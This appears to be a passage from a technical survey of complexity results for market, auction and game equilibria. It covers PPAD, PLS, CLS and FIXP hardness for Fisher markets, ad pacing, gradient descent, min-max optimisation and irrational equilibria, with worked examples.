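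A family of utility functions is non-monotone, roughly, if it allows a market where demand for some good rises with its price. Chen and his co-authors proved that, for any such family, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in markets that combine traders whose utilities come from the family with traders whose utilities are linear.

Economists widely use utilities with constant elasticity of substitution, (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), which are linear at ρ = 1 and approach Leontief utilities as ρ falls towards −∞. Polynomial-time algorithms for finding an approximate market equilibrium already existed for ρ from −1 to 1. A proof that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ρ below −1 settled the complexity of the rest of the family.

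### Markets that only nearly clear

The first hardness results for Fisher markets applied only when the allowed clearing error shrank as the market grew. A real market could probably tolerate a mismatch of a few per cent between supply and demand. For exchange markets, Aviad Rubinstein proved hardness with a constant error, but the constant was unknown and extremely small.

Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026, first presented in 2024). In their approximate equilibrium, every buyer must receive an exactly optimal bundle, but total demand for each good may differ from its supply of one unit by up to ε. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε < 1/11, or about 9 per cent of supply.

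The reduction starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits with feedback in which each node can hold 0, 1 or an undefined value. Each node becomes a good. A price of at least H stands for 1 and a price of at most L stands for 0, where L is far below H. The market also has a reference good that every buyer wants, and H is a small fixed fraction of that good's price.

The construction makes a NOT gate by adding a buyer with a budget of about 4H/11. She normally buys 4/11 of a unit of the input good first, then spends any money left over on the output good if it costs less than H, or on the reference good if it costs more. The other buyers take at most 10/11 of the output good.

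If the input price is at least H, she has no money left after buying her share of the input. But the output good cannot clear without her, because the others buy only about 10/11 of it, which is less than 1 − ε. The output price must therefore be at most L, low enough that she buys the output good first. If the input price is at most L, she still has almost her whole budget after buying her share of the input. At any output price below H, she would spend the rest on the output good and get about 4/11 of a unit or more, but the others leave only about 1/11. The output price must therefore rise to H, where she is willing to spend the remaining money on the reference good.

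Another gate must give at least one definite output even if its input is undefined. It consists of two long chains of NOT gates, whose outputs switch from 0 to 1 at different input prices. If goods clear exactly, one chain switches at 4/13 of H and the other at 12/13 of H, so no input price can leave both outputs undefined. A clearing error widens each switching point into an interval, and at ε = 1/11 the two intervals meet at 2/3 of H.

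Hardness for exchange markets follows from hardness for Fisher markets by a simple translation. A buyer who has 3 per cent of all the money in the Fisher market instead owns 3 per cent of every good in the exchange market. When we scale the prices to add up to the total amount of money, her goods are worth exactly her old budget, so she demands the same bundle and the clearing error is unchanged.

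### Buyers who accept slightly worse bundles

We can also let the buyers make small mistakes. In a (1 − δ)-optimal bundle, a buyer gets at least a fraction 1 − δ of the utility that her budget could buy. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, gave the first hardness results for this relaxation in April:

| Permitted loss δ | Extra condition | Complexity |
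|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | polynomial time |
| one over a polynomial | none | PPAD-hard |
| some small constant | no spending on goods the buyer values at zero | PPAD-hard |
| the same, without that condition | PCP for PPAD | PPAD-hard |

Garg and others obtain their polynomial-time result by maximising the product of the buyers' utilities. The hardness results hold even if all buyers have equal budgets and the goods clear only to within a constant ε < 1/9. The 1/9 bound improves on the earlier bound of 1/11 for exactly optimal bundles.

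The last two rows differ because a buyer can spend a little of her money arbitrarily and still get close to her best utility. If her utility is concave, shrinking her best bundle by a fraction δ loses her at most a fraction δ of her utility, and she can spend the savings on anything. If many buyers spend their savings on the same good, its price no longer encodes the right value. The savings are too small to disturb every gate, but they can disturb some, so the reduction must start from a circuit problem that stays hard when a small fraction of the gates fail. PCP for PPAD is the statement that such a problem exists.

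Deligkas and colleagues also proved that this assumption is necessary. If finding (1 − δ)-optimal bundles is PPAD-hard for some constant δ in a broad class of markets that includes theirs, then PCP for PPAD is true. OpenAI has since announced a proof of PCP for PPAD in a manuscript released in October and listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). That proof would make the hardness for constant δ unconditional.

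### Assigning rooms with artificial money

Some organisations need to assign items such as dormitory rooms without charging for them. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market with artificial money, in which N people each get one unit to spend on N rooms. At the market's prices, each person buys probability shares of rooms that add up to one, and a lottery then assigns the rooms with these probabilities.

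Vazirani and Yannakakis found a fast exact algorithm for the case where each person has at most two different values for the rooms. With four values per person, Thomas Chen, Xi Chen, Binghui Peng and Yannakakis proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when the allowed error is one over a polynomial. In October 2026, Panageas, Shein and colleagues settled the case of three values in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*. They proved that, for any fixed rational number a between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-complete even if everyone values every room at 0, a or 1.

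In their approximate equilibria, every room clears exactly and at least one room has price zero. Each person spends at most 1 + ε, and her expected utility is within ε of the best that one unit of money could buy. They proved hardness unconditionally for ε = c/N, where c is a constant that depends on a. For a small constant ε, they had to assume PCP for PPAD because, as before, people who may lose a little utility can spend money on rooms that are worthless to them. This constant has to be below 1/e ≈ 0.37, because Yonglei Yan and Zhengyang Liu have a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves an error of 1/e.

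To make one price affect another, the proof uses buyers who have to combine a cheap item and an expensive one. With a = 1/2, suppose a buyer values the cheap item at 1/2 and the expensive one at 1, and their prices are q, just below 1, and 3.9. She wants as much of the expensive item as possible, but her shares must add up to one, so she buys (1 − q)/(3.9 − q) of it and makes up the rest with the cheap item. If q rises from 0.96 to 0.98, she spends only about half as much on the expensive item. With many such buyers, a small increase in the cheap item's price causes a large fall in spending on the expensive one.

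### Budgets in advertising auctions

Online advertising platforms auction each slot, and many advertisers have a single budget for thousands of auctions. To keep an advertiser within her budget, the platform often multiplies all her bids by the same number between 0 and 1, called a pacing multiplier. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A pacing equilibrium is a set of multipliers, with a rule for dividing slots between tied bidders, at which nobody exceeds her budget and anyone with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

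Suppose two advertisers compete for a single divisible slot. The first values it at 10 and has a budget of 4, and the second values it at 6 and has a budget of 6. If both bid their full values, the first wins and owes 6, which exceeds her budget. In equilibrium, her multiplier of 0.6 lowers her bid to 6, which ties the second advertiser's bid. She gets two-thirds of the slot for 4, and the second advertiser gets the rest for 2.

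With many auctions, each multiplier affects the others. If one advertiser's multiplier rises, her rivals pay more in the auctions where she comes second, so some of them must lower their own multipliers. Prices then fall in other auctions, which lets other advertisers bid more. Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar proved in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) that finding even an approximate pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Their proof applied only when the allowed error was as small as one over a polynomial, and Chen and Yuhao Li extended the hardness result to a constant error in 2025.

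Christian Borgs and others proposed in 2007 that advertisers adjust their bids gradually according to how fast they spend, and conjectured that this process converges quickly in repeated second-price auctions. Chen, Kroer and Kumar's result refutes the conjecture unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

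## Gradient descent and min-max optimisation

Minimising a cost function is also a fixed-point problem, because a projected gradient step does not move a stationary point. Each step lowers the cost, whereas games and markets generally have no quantity that falls with every step. This appears to make stationary points easier to find than Nash equilibria, though they are still hard to find to high precision. If one player minimises the cost and another maximises it, this advantage disappears, and the problem becomes as hard as any in PPAD.

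### Local search and the class PLS

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS, short for "polynomial local search", in 1988. The input of its standard problem is a pair of circuits. For each of 2ⁿ candidates v, the circuit S suggests another candidate and the circuit V computes a cost. The task is to find a v for which the suggestion is no improvement:

V(S(v)) ≥ V(v).

PLS consists of all total search problems that reduce to the following problem. Given a finite set of candidates, an efficient way to compute each candidate's value, and an efficient rule that suggests another candidate from the current one, find a candidate whose suggested replacement does not have a lower value. A candidate with the lowest value is always a solution. Following the suggestions from any starting point also leads to a solution, because the value keeps falling and no candidate repeats, but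 this may take exponentially many steps.

In END-OF-LINE we can follow a path backwards as well as forwards, but we have no function that measures our progress. Local search has such a function, but several candidates can lead to the same next candidate, so paths can merge and we cannot retrace them. Most researchers believe that neither PPAD nor PLS contains the other, and proofs that treat the circuits as black boxes cannot show that either class contains the other.

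### Why gradient descent belongs to both classes

Suppose that a cost f takes values between 0 and 1, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Let x′ be the point that x moves to in a projected gradient step of size 1/L. The limit on the gradient's change gives

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), x′ − x⟩ + (L/2)|x′ − x|²,

and by the test for nearest points, the inner product is at most −L|x′ − x|². Therefore

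f(x′) ≤ f(x) − (L/2)|x′ − x|².

A quantity that falls with every step is called a potential. Finding a point where the next step lowers f by at most ε is a local search problem, so it is in PLS. Finding a point that the next step moves by at most ε is a fixed-point problem, so it is in PPAD. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proved that these two problems are equally hard, and that both are equivalent to finding an approximate stationary point.

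The inequality also limits the number of steps gradient descent can take. A step that moves the point by more than ε lowers f by more than Lε²/2, so there are at most 2/(Lε²) such steps. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit is two million steps, however many variables there are. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, it is 2 × 10²⁰. A polynomial-time algorithm would have to finish in time polynomial in the number of digits of ε, and the problem can be hard only by this standard.

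### Two problems in one landscape

In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search). Its standard problem is to find a point x with p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε, given a continuous potential p and a continuous map g. They conjectured that CLS is smaller than the intersection of PPAD and PLS. At the time, the only known complete problems for the intersection looked artificial. In one, the input is an END-OF-LINE instance and an unrelated instance of a PLS-complete problem, and a solution to either counts as an answer. Any problem in both classes reduces to this one, because it reduces to each half separately.

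Fearnley and colleagues refuted the conjecture. They proved that finding an approximate stationary point is complete for the intersection, even for functions of two variables on the square [0,1]². Gradient descent is a form of continuous local search, so

CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

A fast algorithm for finding stationary points to high precision could take any END-OF-LINE instance and any PLS instance and solve at least one of them, though we could not choose which.

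The proof represents both halves of the artificial problem as one landscape over the square. The vertices of the END-OF-LINE graph lie in order along the diagonal, starting near the origin. The landscape slopes down towards the origin, except along narrow paths that represent the edges and slope down away from the origin. A path therefore runs downhill if its edge leads to a higher-numbered vertex and uphill if it leads to a lower-numbered one. Stationary points appear where a path starts or stops, except at the known start. These points correspond to the solutions of END-OF-LINE.

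Stationary points also appear where a path turns back. In the eight-vertex example from earlier, the path 0 → 3 → 1 runs downhill to 3 and then uphill to 1, so there is a stationary point at 3 although no path ends there. The path 4 → 2 → 5 runs uphill to 2 and then downhill to 5, which creates another such false solution at 2. If a drawing could avoid all false solutions, PPAD would be contained in PLS, so probably no such drawing exists.

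Fearnley and colleagues instead make the false solutions hard to find. At each turning point they place a labyrinth that encodes the PLS instance. Inside it, every candidate with an improving suggestion has its own path, which normally joins the path of the suggested candidate. If the suggested candidate cannot be improved further, the path stops at a stationary point. The labyrinth has no other stationary points, so every stationary point in the landscape gives a solution to END-OF-LINE or to the local search problem.

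A circuit computes the heights and slopes at the points of a very fine grid, and smooth polynomials fill in the small squares between them. The proof must show that these polynomials add no new stationary points. There are 101 kinds of small square, but by symmetry the proof only has to check four cases.

### Paths with a potential

The intersection also has a complete problem that involves no geometry. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) defines END-OF-POTENTIAL-LINE by adding to END-OF-LINE a third circuit that assigns each vertex a whole number. An edge exists only if this number increases along it, so there can be no cycles. A solution is either an end of a path other than the known start, or a place where the circuits specify an edge but the number fails to increase. The problem is in PPAD because the task is to find an end of a path, and in PLS because the number increases with every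 step.

Göös, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Further Collapses in TFNP*, proved that this problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. They had expected the opposite and spent nine months trying to prove that the problem was easier than CLS in the black-box setting.

The proof must turn local search, where paths can merge, into a graph where they cannot. It uses a PPAD-complete version of the pigeonhole principle, in which K + 1 paths enter a region with only K exits. Some path must end inside the region, but finding it is hard. A chain of these regions can reduce many paths to a few, which imitates merging. A path then ends either at a local optimum or inside a region, where its endpoint solves the pigeonhole problem.

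### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each road depends only on how many players use it. Let ℓₑ(k) be the delay on road e with k users, and nₑ the current number of users. Rosenthal found in 1973 that these games have a potential,

Φ = Σₑ (ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + ⋯ + ℓₑ(nₑ)).

If one player switches routes, Φ changes by exactly as much as her own delay. Suppose road A takes 2k minutes with k drivers and road B takes 3k minutes. If two drivers take A, each needs 4 minutes and Φ = 2 + 4 = 6. If one moves to B, her delay falls to 3 minutes and Φ falls to 2 + 3 = 5. Players who keep switching to better routes, one at a time, must therefore reach a pure equilibrium. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

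Finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, might be easier than finding a pure one. This problem is in PLS because a pure equilibrium is a valid answer, and it is also in PPAD. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that it is complete for the intersection of the two classes, which is CLS. It is therefore probably easier than finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, but it has no fast algorithm unless every problem in CLS has one.

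Babichenko and Rubinstein's reduction uses interactions between five players at a time, and the players' sets of resources need not be routes through a network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved in September that the problem remains CLS-complete when these sets are routes, even if the delay on every road is proportional to its traffic. They first proved CLS-completeness for network coordination games, in which each player has two actions and plays a game of common interest with each neighbour.

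The potential of a network coordination game is a quadratic polynomial with products of different variables but no squares. Researchers already knew that finding stationary points on a cube is CLS-complete for quadratic polynomials with squares. Squares can force every stationary point into the interior, as in (x − 1/2)², whose only stationary point on [0, 1] is 1/2. Without squares, the polynomial always has a minimum at a corner of the cube, where every variable is 0 or 1, so the reduction must work even when the solution is a corner.

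Anagnostides and colleagues therefore encode the original problem in two ways and link the encodings with control variables. The first encoding replaces each x² by xy, where y is a copy of x. The second is a local search over a fine grid, whose local optima correspond to corners. If any control variable is strictly between 0 and 1, the copies agree and give a stationary point of the original polynomial. If all of them are 0 or 1, they form a local optimum of the grid search, which also gives a stationary point.

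### Min-max problems and joint constraints

In a min-max problem with objective f(x, y), the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y. A stationary pair is an approximate fixed point of the descent-ascent map, where neither player can gain more than ε to first order. Fast algorithms find such pairs if f is convex in x and concave in y. Without this assumption, a stationary pair still exists and finding one is in PPAD, but f no longer works as a potential because the minimiser's steps lower it and the maximiser's steps raise it.

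An easily computed potential probably does not exist for Nash equilibria of general games either. Biggar and colleagues proved that CLS would equal PPAD if every nondegenerate game had both an efficiently computable rule for adjusting strategies that always led to a Nash equilibrium and an efficiently computable potential that fell along the way.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-complete under joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. In contrast to minimisation, the problem is hard even when 1/ε is only polynomial in the number of variables. The hard functions in this proof and later simplifications of it have the form

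f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

and the constraints keep x and y close together. The gradient with respect to y is −F(x). The gradient with respect to x is F(x) plus a term that is negligible when x is close to y. The minimiser and the maximiser therefore both move in the direction −F(x), and they stop only near a solution of the variational inequality for F, which can encode any fixed-point problem.

Without the joint constraint, this function can have stationary points that do not give solutions to the variational inequality. For example, let F(x) = 0.7 − x for x in [0, 1], so that the variational inequality has the solutions 0, 0.7 and 1. If x and y can each take any value in [0, 1], the pair (0.85, 1) is also stationary, because the slope in x is zero and the function increases in y, which is already at its upper limit.

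This proof needs the joint constraints because f is linear in y. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that if the players' constraints are independent and f is concave in y, known methods need a number of evaluations that is only polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* shows that finding a local solution is PPAD-hard even for bilinear f when the joint constraints differ between the minimiser and the maximiser.

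### Independent constraints

In many applications, neither player limits the other's choices, as when one neural network learns to produce realistic images and a second learns to detect them. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard in this case too. Their result applies when each player can choose any point of the cube [0,1]ᵈ and 1/ε is polynomial in d.

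Bernasconi and Castiglioni use the distance between the players to store information. Imitation games don't work here because they need one player who gains by matching the other, and in a min-max problem the other player would then gain by moving away. The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, the circuit problem with an undefined value that was also used to prove the hardness result for Fisher markets. Each player has a block of variables for each node of the circuit. The node's value is 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together.

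The function f pulls the blocks together when a gate's output should be 0, so another term has to push them apart when the output should be 1. Brouwer's theorem implies that any term of the required kind leaves at least one stationary pair where the blocks are equal. The proof therefore uses a term from a linear variational inequality, chosen so that finding these unwanted pairs is PPAD-hard. Every stationary pair then gives either a valid assignment for the circuit or a solution of the inequality. The circuit and the inequality both come from the same END-OF-LINE instance, so either answer solves that instance.

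Each gate also disturbs the variables it reads. To cancel this effect, the proof makes n copies of each block and adds a term Mᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|² for the i-th copy. The weights Mᵢ are evenly spaced guesses at the size of the disturbance. The disturbance grows only like log n while the range of guesses grows like n, so some guesses are nearly right when n is large enough.

This result depends on the assumption that PPAD contains hard problems. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound without any such assumption, for algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it and its gradient. Even if 1/ε is polynomial in d, the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with a power of d. The bound holds however much the algorithm computes between evaluations, so it rules out any efficient method similar to gradient descent. By contrast, minimisation needs only about 1/ε² evaluations.

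### Simple functions and team games

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but two groups showed independently in June 2026 that quadratic polynomials are enough for hardness. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when the polynomial has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. The other proof is in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026).

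Both groups start from cubic polynomials and remove the cubic terms. An exact translation into a quadratic problem is impossible, because a quadratic problem always has a rational solution, while a cubic one may have only irrational ones. Anagnostides and colleagues approximate x³ by its tangents. The tangent at p is 3p²x − 2p³, and for x between 0 and 1 the highest tangent is close to x³ if the values of p are close together. Extra variables select the highest tangent. Each tangent is linear in x, so multiplying it by one of these variables gives only quadratic terms.

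These results also settle the complexity of team zero-sum games. The members of a team share a payoff, one team's gain is the other's loss, and each player randomises independently of her teammates. The complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium depends on the sizes of the teams:

| Teams | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| one against one | polynomial time | exact |
| two or more against one | CLS-complete | exponentially small ε |
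| two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | ε of one over a polynomial |

A single opponent's payoff is linear in her own mixed strategy, so it is easy to compute how much the team loses to her best reply. This loss can act as a potential for the team. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves CLS-hardness for teams of two against one by using the opponent to force the two teammates to play the same strategy.

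The pattern is similar in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate two-player games. Opponents play zero-sum games, and teammates play games of common interest. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) notes that if no teammates interact, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that the problem is CLS-complete if teammates interact on only one team. If they interact on both teams, it is PPAD-complete by the results of June 2026.

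Requiring a symmetric solution also makes min-max problems hard. In a symmetric problem, swapping x and y reverses the sign of f, and a symmetric solution has x = y. This requirement replaces the joint constraint used in the earlier proofs. The 2025 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that finding a symmetric solution is PPAD-complete even for quadratic functions, as is finding a symmetric equilibrium in symmetric team games of three against three. A solution with x ≠ y need not exist, and finding one is NP-hard.

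### One variable for each player

All these PPAD-hardness proofs for independent constraints use many variables or actions. If x and y are single numbers, checking a fine grid finds a stationary pair in time polynomial in 1/ε. As with minimisation, the problem can then be hard only for exponentially small ε. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved in October that it is CLS-hard for such ε. They also proved that any deterministic algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations.

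The construction adapts the landscape for gradient descent, but starts from END-OF-POTENTIAL-LINE instead of two separate problems. In the interior of the square, minimisation and min-max optimisation have the same exact stationary points, because both partial derivatives must be zero. On the boundary the points can differ because the second player is maximising, so the proof needs new paths and a separate analysis of the edges. The two-variable min-max problem is in PPAD, which leaves its exact complexity somewhere between CLS and PPAD.

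## Exact equilibria, irrational numbers and the class FIXP

The hardness results so far concern approximate solutions or exact solutions that are fractions. In a game with three or more players, every exact equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, whose digits never end or repeat. Even finding a point close to such an equilibrium appears to be harder than any problem in PPAD.

### Why a third player brings in irrational numbers

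In a two-player game, the expected payoff of each pure strategy is a linear function of the other player's probabilities. Once we know which strategies the players use in some equilibrium, the remaining conditions are linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, so they have a rational solution. With three players, expected payoffs contain products of two players' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear.

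Nash already knew in 1951 that a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria. A construction by Bubelis, which Etessami and Yannakakis adapt, turns the root of a polynomial into an equilibrium probability. For 2x² − 1, whose only root between 0 and 1 is 1/√2, the game is as follows:

- The first player chooses between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky one, which pays 2, 0 or −1 if the second player chooses the letter a, b or c.
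- The second player gets 1 for choosing the same letter as the third, and 0 otherwise.
- The third player gets 1 for choosing the letter after the second player's, where a comes after c. She loses 1 if the first player plays safe and she matches the second player's letter, or if the first player takes the risk and she chooses a.

Let s be the probability of the safe action, and let p, q and r be the probabilities with which the second player chooses a, b and c. The third player's expected payoffs are then

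a: r − s·p − (1 − s),  b: p − s·q,  c: q − s·r.

They add up to zero. If one of them were negative, the third player would never choose that letter, so the second would avoid it too, and going through the three letters shows that this is impossible in equilibrium. All three payoffs are therefore zero, which gives q = s·r and p = s²·r. The risky action then has an expected payoff of

(2s² − 1) / (s² + s + 1).

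If this payoff were positive, the first player would always take the risk, so s would be 0 and the payoff would be −1. If it were negative, she would always play safe, so s would be 1 and the payoff would be 1/3. The payoff must therefore be zero, which gives s = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. In the only equilibrium, the second player's probabilities are about 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and the third player chooses each letter with probability 1/3.

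### Nearly fixed points and points near a fixed point

A computer cannot print all the digits of 1/√2, so it has to approximate. It can look for a point that f moves by at most ε, which Etessami and Yannakakis call weak approximation, or for a point within ε of a true fixed point, which they call strong approximation.

A strong approximation is also a weak one, with a slightly larger error, unless f changes very abruptly. If f at most doubles distances, for example, it moves a point within δ of a fixed point by at most 3δ. The converse is false even in one dimension. Take the map

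f(x) = min{1, x + δ} on the interval [0, 1].

A continuous function from [0, 1] to itself can have 1 as its only fixed point and still move 0 by only a small amount δ. So 0 is nearly fixed, although it is as far as possible from the fixed point.

We could rule out such points by requiring ε to be smaller than δ, but a short program can produce an extremely small δ. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives about 10⁻³⁰⁸, and squaring it 40 times gives a number with more than 300 billion zeros after the decimal point. Just writing down a suitable ε would take exponentially long.

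An approximate equilibrium of a game can also be far from any exact one. Etessami and Yannakakis constructed four-player games with a single equilibrium, in which the first player uses two particular strategies with tiny probabilities, one twice as large as the other. The fourth player gets a payoff of 1 for correctly guessing which strategy the first player chooses. In equilibrium she always guesses the likelier of the two, but always guessing the other barely lowers her expected payoff. If she does so, the resulting profile is an ε-approximate equilibrium for a doubly exponentially small ε, yet it gives probability 1 to a guess that has probability 0 in the exact equilibrium.

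This cannot happen with two players. For every two-player game and every distance δ, there is an ε of moderate encoding length such that every ε-approximate equilibrium is within δ of an exact one.

Which kind of approximation matters depends on the use. An ε-approximate equilibrium is meaningful in itself, because nobody has much reason to deviate from it. In other problems, the map is only a tool for finding its fixed point. Suppose every member of a population has no children or two, with equal probability. The chance x that one member's line dies out satisfies x = 1/2 + x²/2, so it is 1. The map on the right-hand side moves 0.9 by only 0.005, but 0.9 differs from the correct answer by 0.1.

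### Maps made from arithmetic

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for exact fixed points. The input is an arithmetic circuit without feedback, built from rational constants and the gates +, −, ×, ÷, max and min. The circuit computes a continuous map from a cube, or another region with flat faces, to itself, and never divides by zero there. The task is to find a fixed point of the map. FIXP contains every problem that reduces to this one in such a way that each coordinate of the original solution is a rational multiple of one coordinate of the fixed point, plus a rational constant. An approximation of the fixed point therefore gives an approximation of the original solution.

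The class does not change if we add gates for square and other roots, or if we allow only +, × and max with rational constants. Balls and ellipsoids can also replace the cube.

Nash's map uses only the permitted operations, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that this problem and its strong approximation version are both FIXP-complete for three or more players. Finding exact market prices is also FIXP-complete if the input gives excess demand as an algebraic formula. Uzawa's formula, which turns any map of the price simplex into an excess demand function, needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

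If the circuit can only add, take maxima and multiply by constants, the map is piecewise linear. On each piece, x = f(x) is a system of linear equations, so some fixed point is rational and has a moderate number of digits. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding exact fixed points of such maps is PPAD-complete.

With two players, Nash's map still multiplies probabilities, but the projected map described earlier has the same fixed points and is piecewise linear. It adds each strategy's payoff, which is linear in the opponent's probabilities, to that strategy's probability. It then projects the result onto the simplex by subtracting a common amount from all coordinates and replacing negative values with zero. Finding fixed points of piecewise-linear maps is therefore PPAD-hard, because finding two-player equilibria is PPAD-hard.

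### Sums of square roots

The square-root-sum problem is to decide, for given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k, whether

√d₁ + √d₂ + ⋯ + √dₙ ≤ k.

The sum-of-square-roots problem comes up whenever a program has to compare the length of a route through points in the plane with a given bound. For example, the program may need to decide whether √6 + √57 is less than 10. To three decimal places the roots are 2.449 and 7.550, which add up to 9.999, but rounding could account for the difference from 10. A fourth decimal place shows that the sum is below 10. With more roots the gap may be far smaller, and the known bounds guarantee a correct answer only with exponentially many digits in the worst case. Since the 1970s, nobody has shown that the problem is in NP, let alone in P.

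A one-dimensional map shows why strong approximation is at least as hard. Let c be the sum of the roots minus k, and let f(x) be x + c, cut off at 0 and 1. If c is positive, the only fixed point is 1, and if c is negative, it is 0. Any point within less than 1/2 of a fixed point therefore reveals the sign of c. (If c is zero, every point is fixed, but a polynomial-time algorithm can detect this case in advance.)

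To prove the same for games, Etessami and Yannakakis follow these steps:

1. They choose an integer R larger than k and the sum of the dᵢ, so that all the numbers they need lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each dᵢ, a copy of the three-player construction for the polynomial R²x² − dᵢ produces the probability √dᵢ/R. Copies for linear polynomials add these numbers and produce k/R.
3. They combine all the copies into one ten-player game and translate it into a three-player game. It has a single equilibrium, where the first player uses two particular strategies with probabilities proportional to the sum of the roots and to k.
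4. A fourth player gets 1 for guessing which strategy the first player chooses. In equilibrium, she always guesses the first of these strategies if the sum is greater than k, and never does if it is smaller.

Approximating the fourth player's probability with an error below 1/2 is therefore enough to solve the square-root-sum problem. A variant of the last step needs only three players and makes the relevant probability either 0 or almost 1. If strong approximation were in NP, the square-root-sum problem would be too.

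The reduction also works for a more general problem called PosSLP. Its input is a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that starts from 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether the final number is positive. Repeated squaring can give this number exponentially many digits. An efficient method for PosSLP would let an ordinary computer simulate a machine that performs each exact arithmetic operation in a single step, however long the fractions are.

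With three players, strong approximation remains as hard as both problems even if we know that the game has only one equilibrium and that it uses every strategy. Similarly, in an economy where prices add up to 1, telling whether a good's equilibrium price is close to 0 or close to 1 is as hard as both problems, even if there is only one equilibrium.

### Exact equilibria in second-price auctions

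Irrational equilibria also occur in models of online advertising. In November 2026, Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three settings:

- **Return-on-investment pacing.** Each bidder has a pacing multiplier between 1 and 1 + δ, and may not pay more in total than her winnings are worth to her. If she pays less, she must use the highest multiplier. The result holds for every fixed rational δ > 0.
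- **Sponsored shopping.** Sellers with budgets compete for ranked advertising slots, and one seller can own several products. Each seller has one pacing multiplier for all her products, and the price of a slot is the next lower bid from a different seller.
- **Throttling.** Bids are fixed, and each bidder controls her spending by entering all the auctions with some probability and otherwise staying out of all of them. The problem is FIXP-complete even if each item has at most three positive bids, all of them different.

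A small throttling example has an irrational equilibrium. Ann and Ben each have a budget of 1, and Cara has more money than she can spend:

| Item | Highest bid | Second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, 2 | Ben, 1 |
| 2 | Ben, 2 | Ann, 1 |
| 3 | Ann, 2 | Cara, 1 |
| 4 | Ben, 2 | Cara, 1 |

Cara always takes part. If Ann takes part with probability x and Ben with probability y, Ann expects to pay xy for item 1 and x for item 3. In equilibrium she spends exactly her budget, so x = 1/(1 + y). Likewise, y = 1/(1 + x). Both probabilities therefore equal the positive solution of x² + x = 1, which is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

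The function 1/(1 + y) is also central to the proof. The second-highest bid is a piecewise-linear function of the bids, so prices alone cannot multiply two numbers. Earlier FIXP-hardness proofs had to build a gate for products or squares in each new model. Shimizu shows that generalised circuits are FIXP-complete even if their only gates are reciprocal gates of this kind and linear gates with outputs cut off at 0 and 1. Reciprocals are enough because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), so taking the reciprocal of this difference and subtracting x gives x². Products then follow from xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

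Budget pacing always has a rational equilibrium, and finding one exactly is in PPAD. Having irrational solutions does not by itself make a problem FIXP-hard. Whether computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-hard remains open for the Hylland–Zeckhauser room market and for exchange markets where traders' utilities have constant elasticity of substitution.

### A better upper bound from logic

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Deciding whether a game has an exact equilibrium whose probabilities lie within given bounds is one such problem, so a computer can approximate an exact equilibrium by solving it for different bounds.

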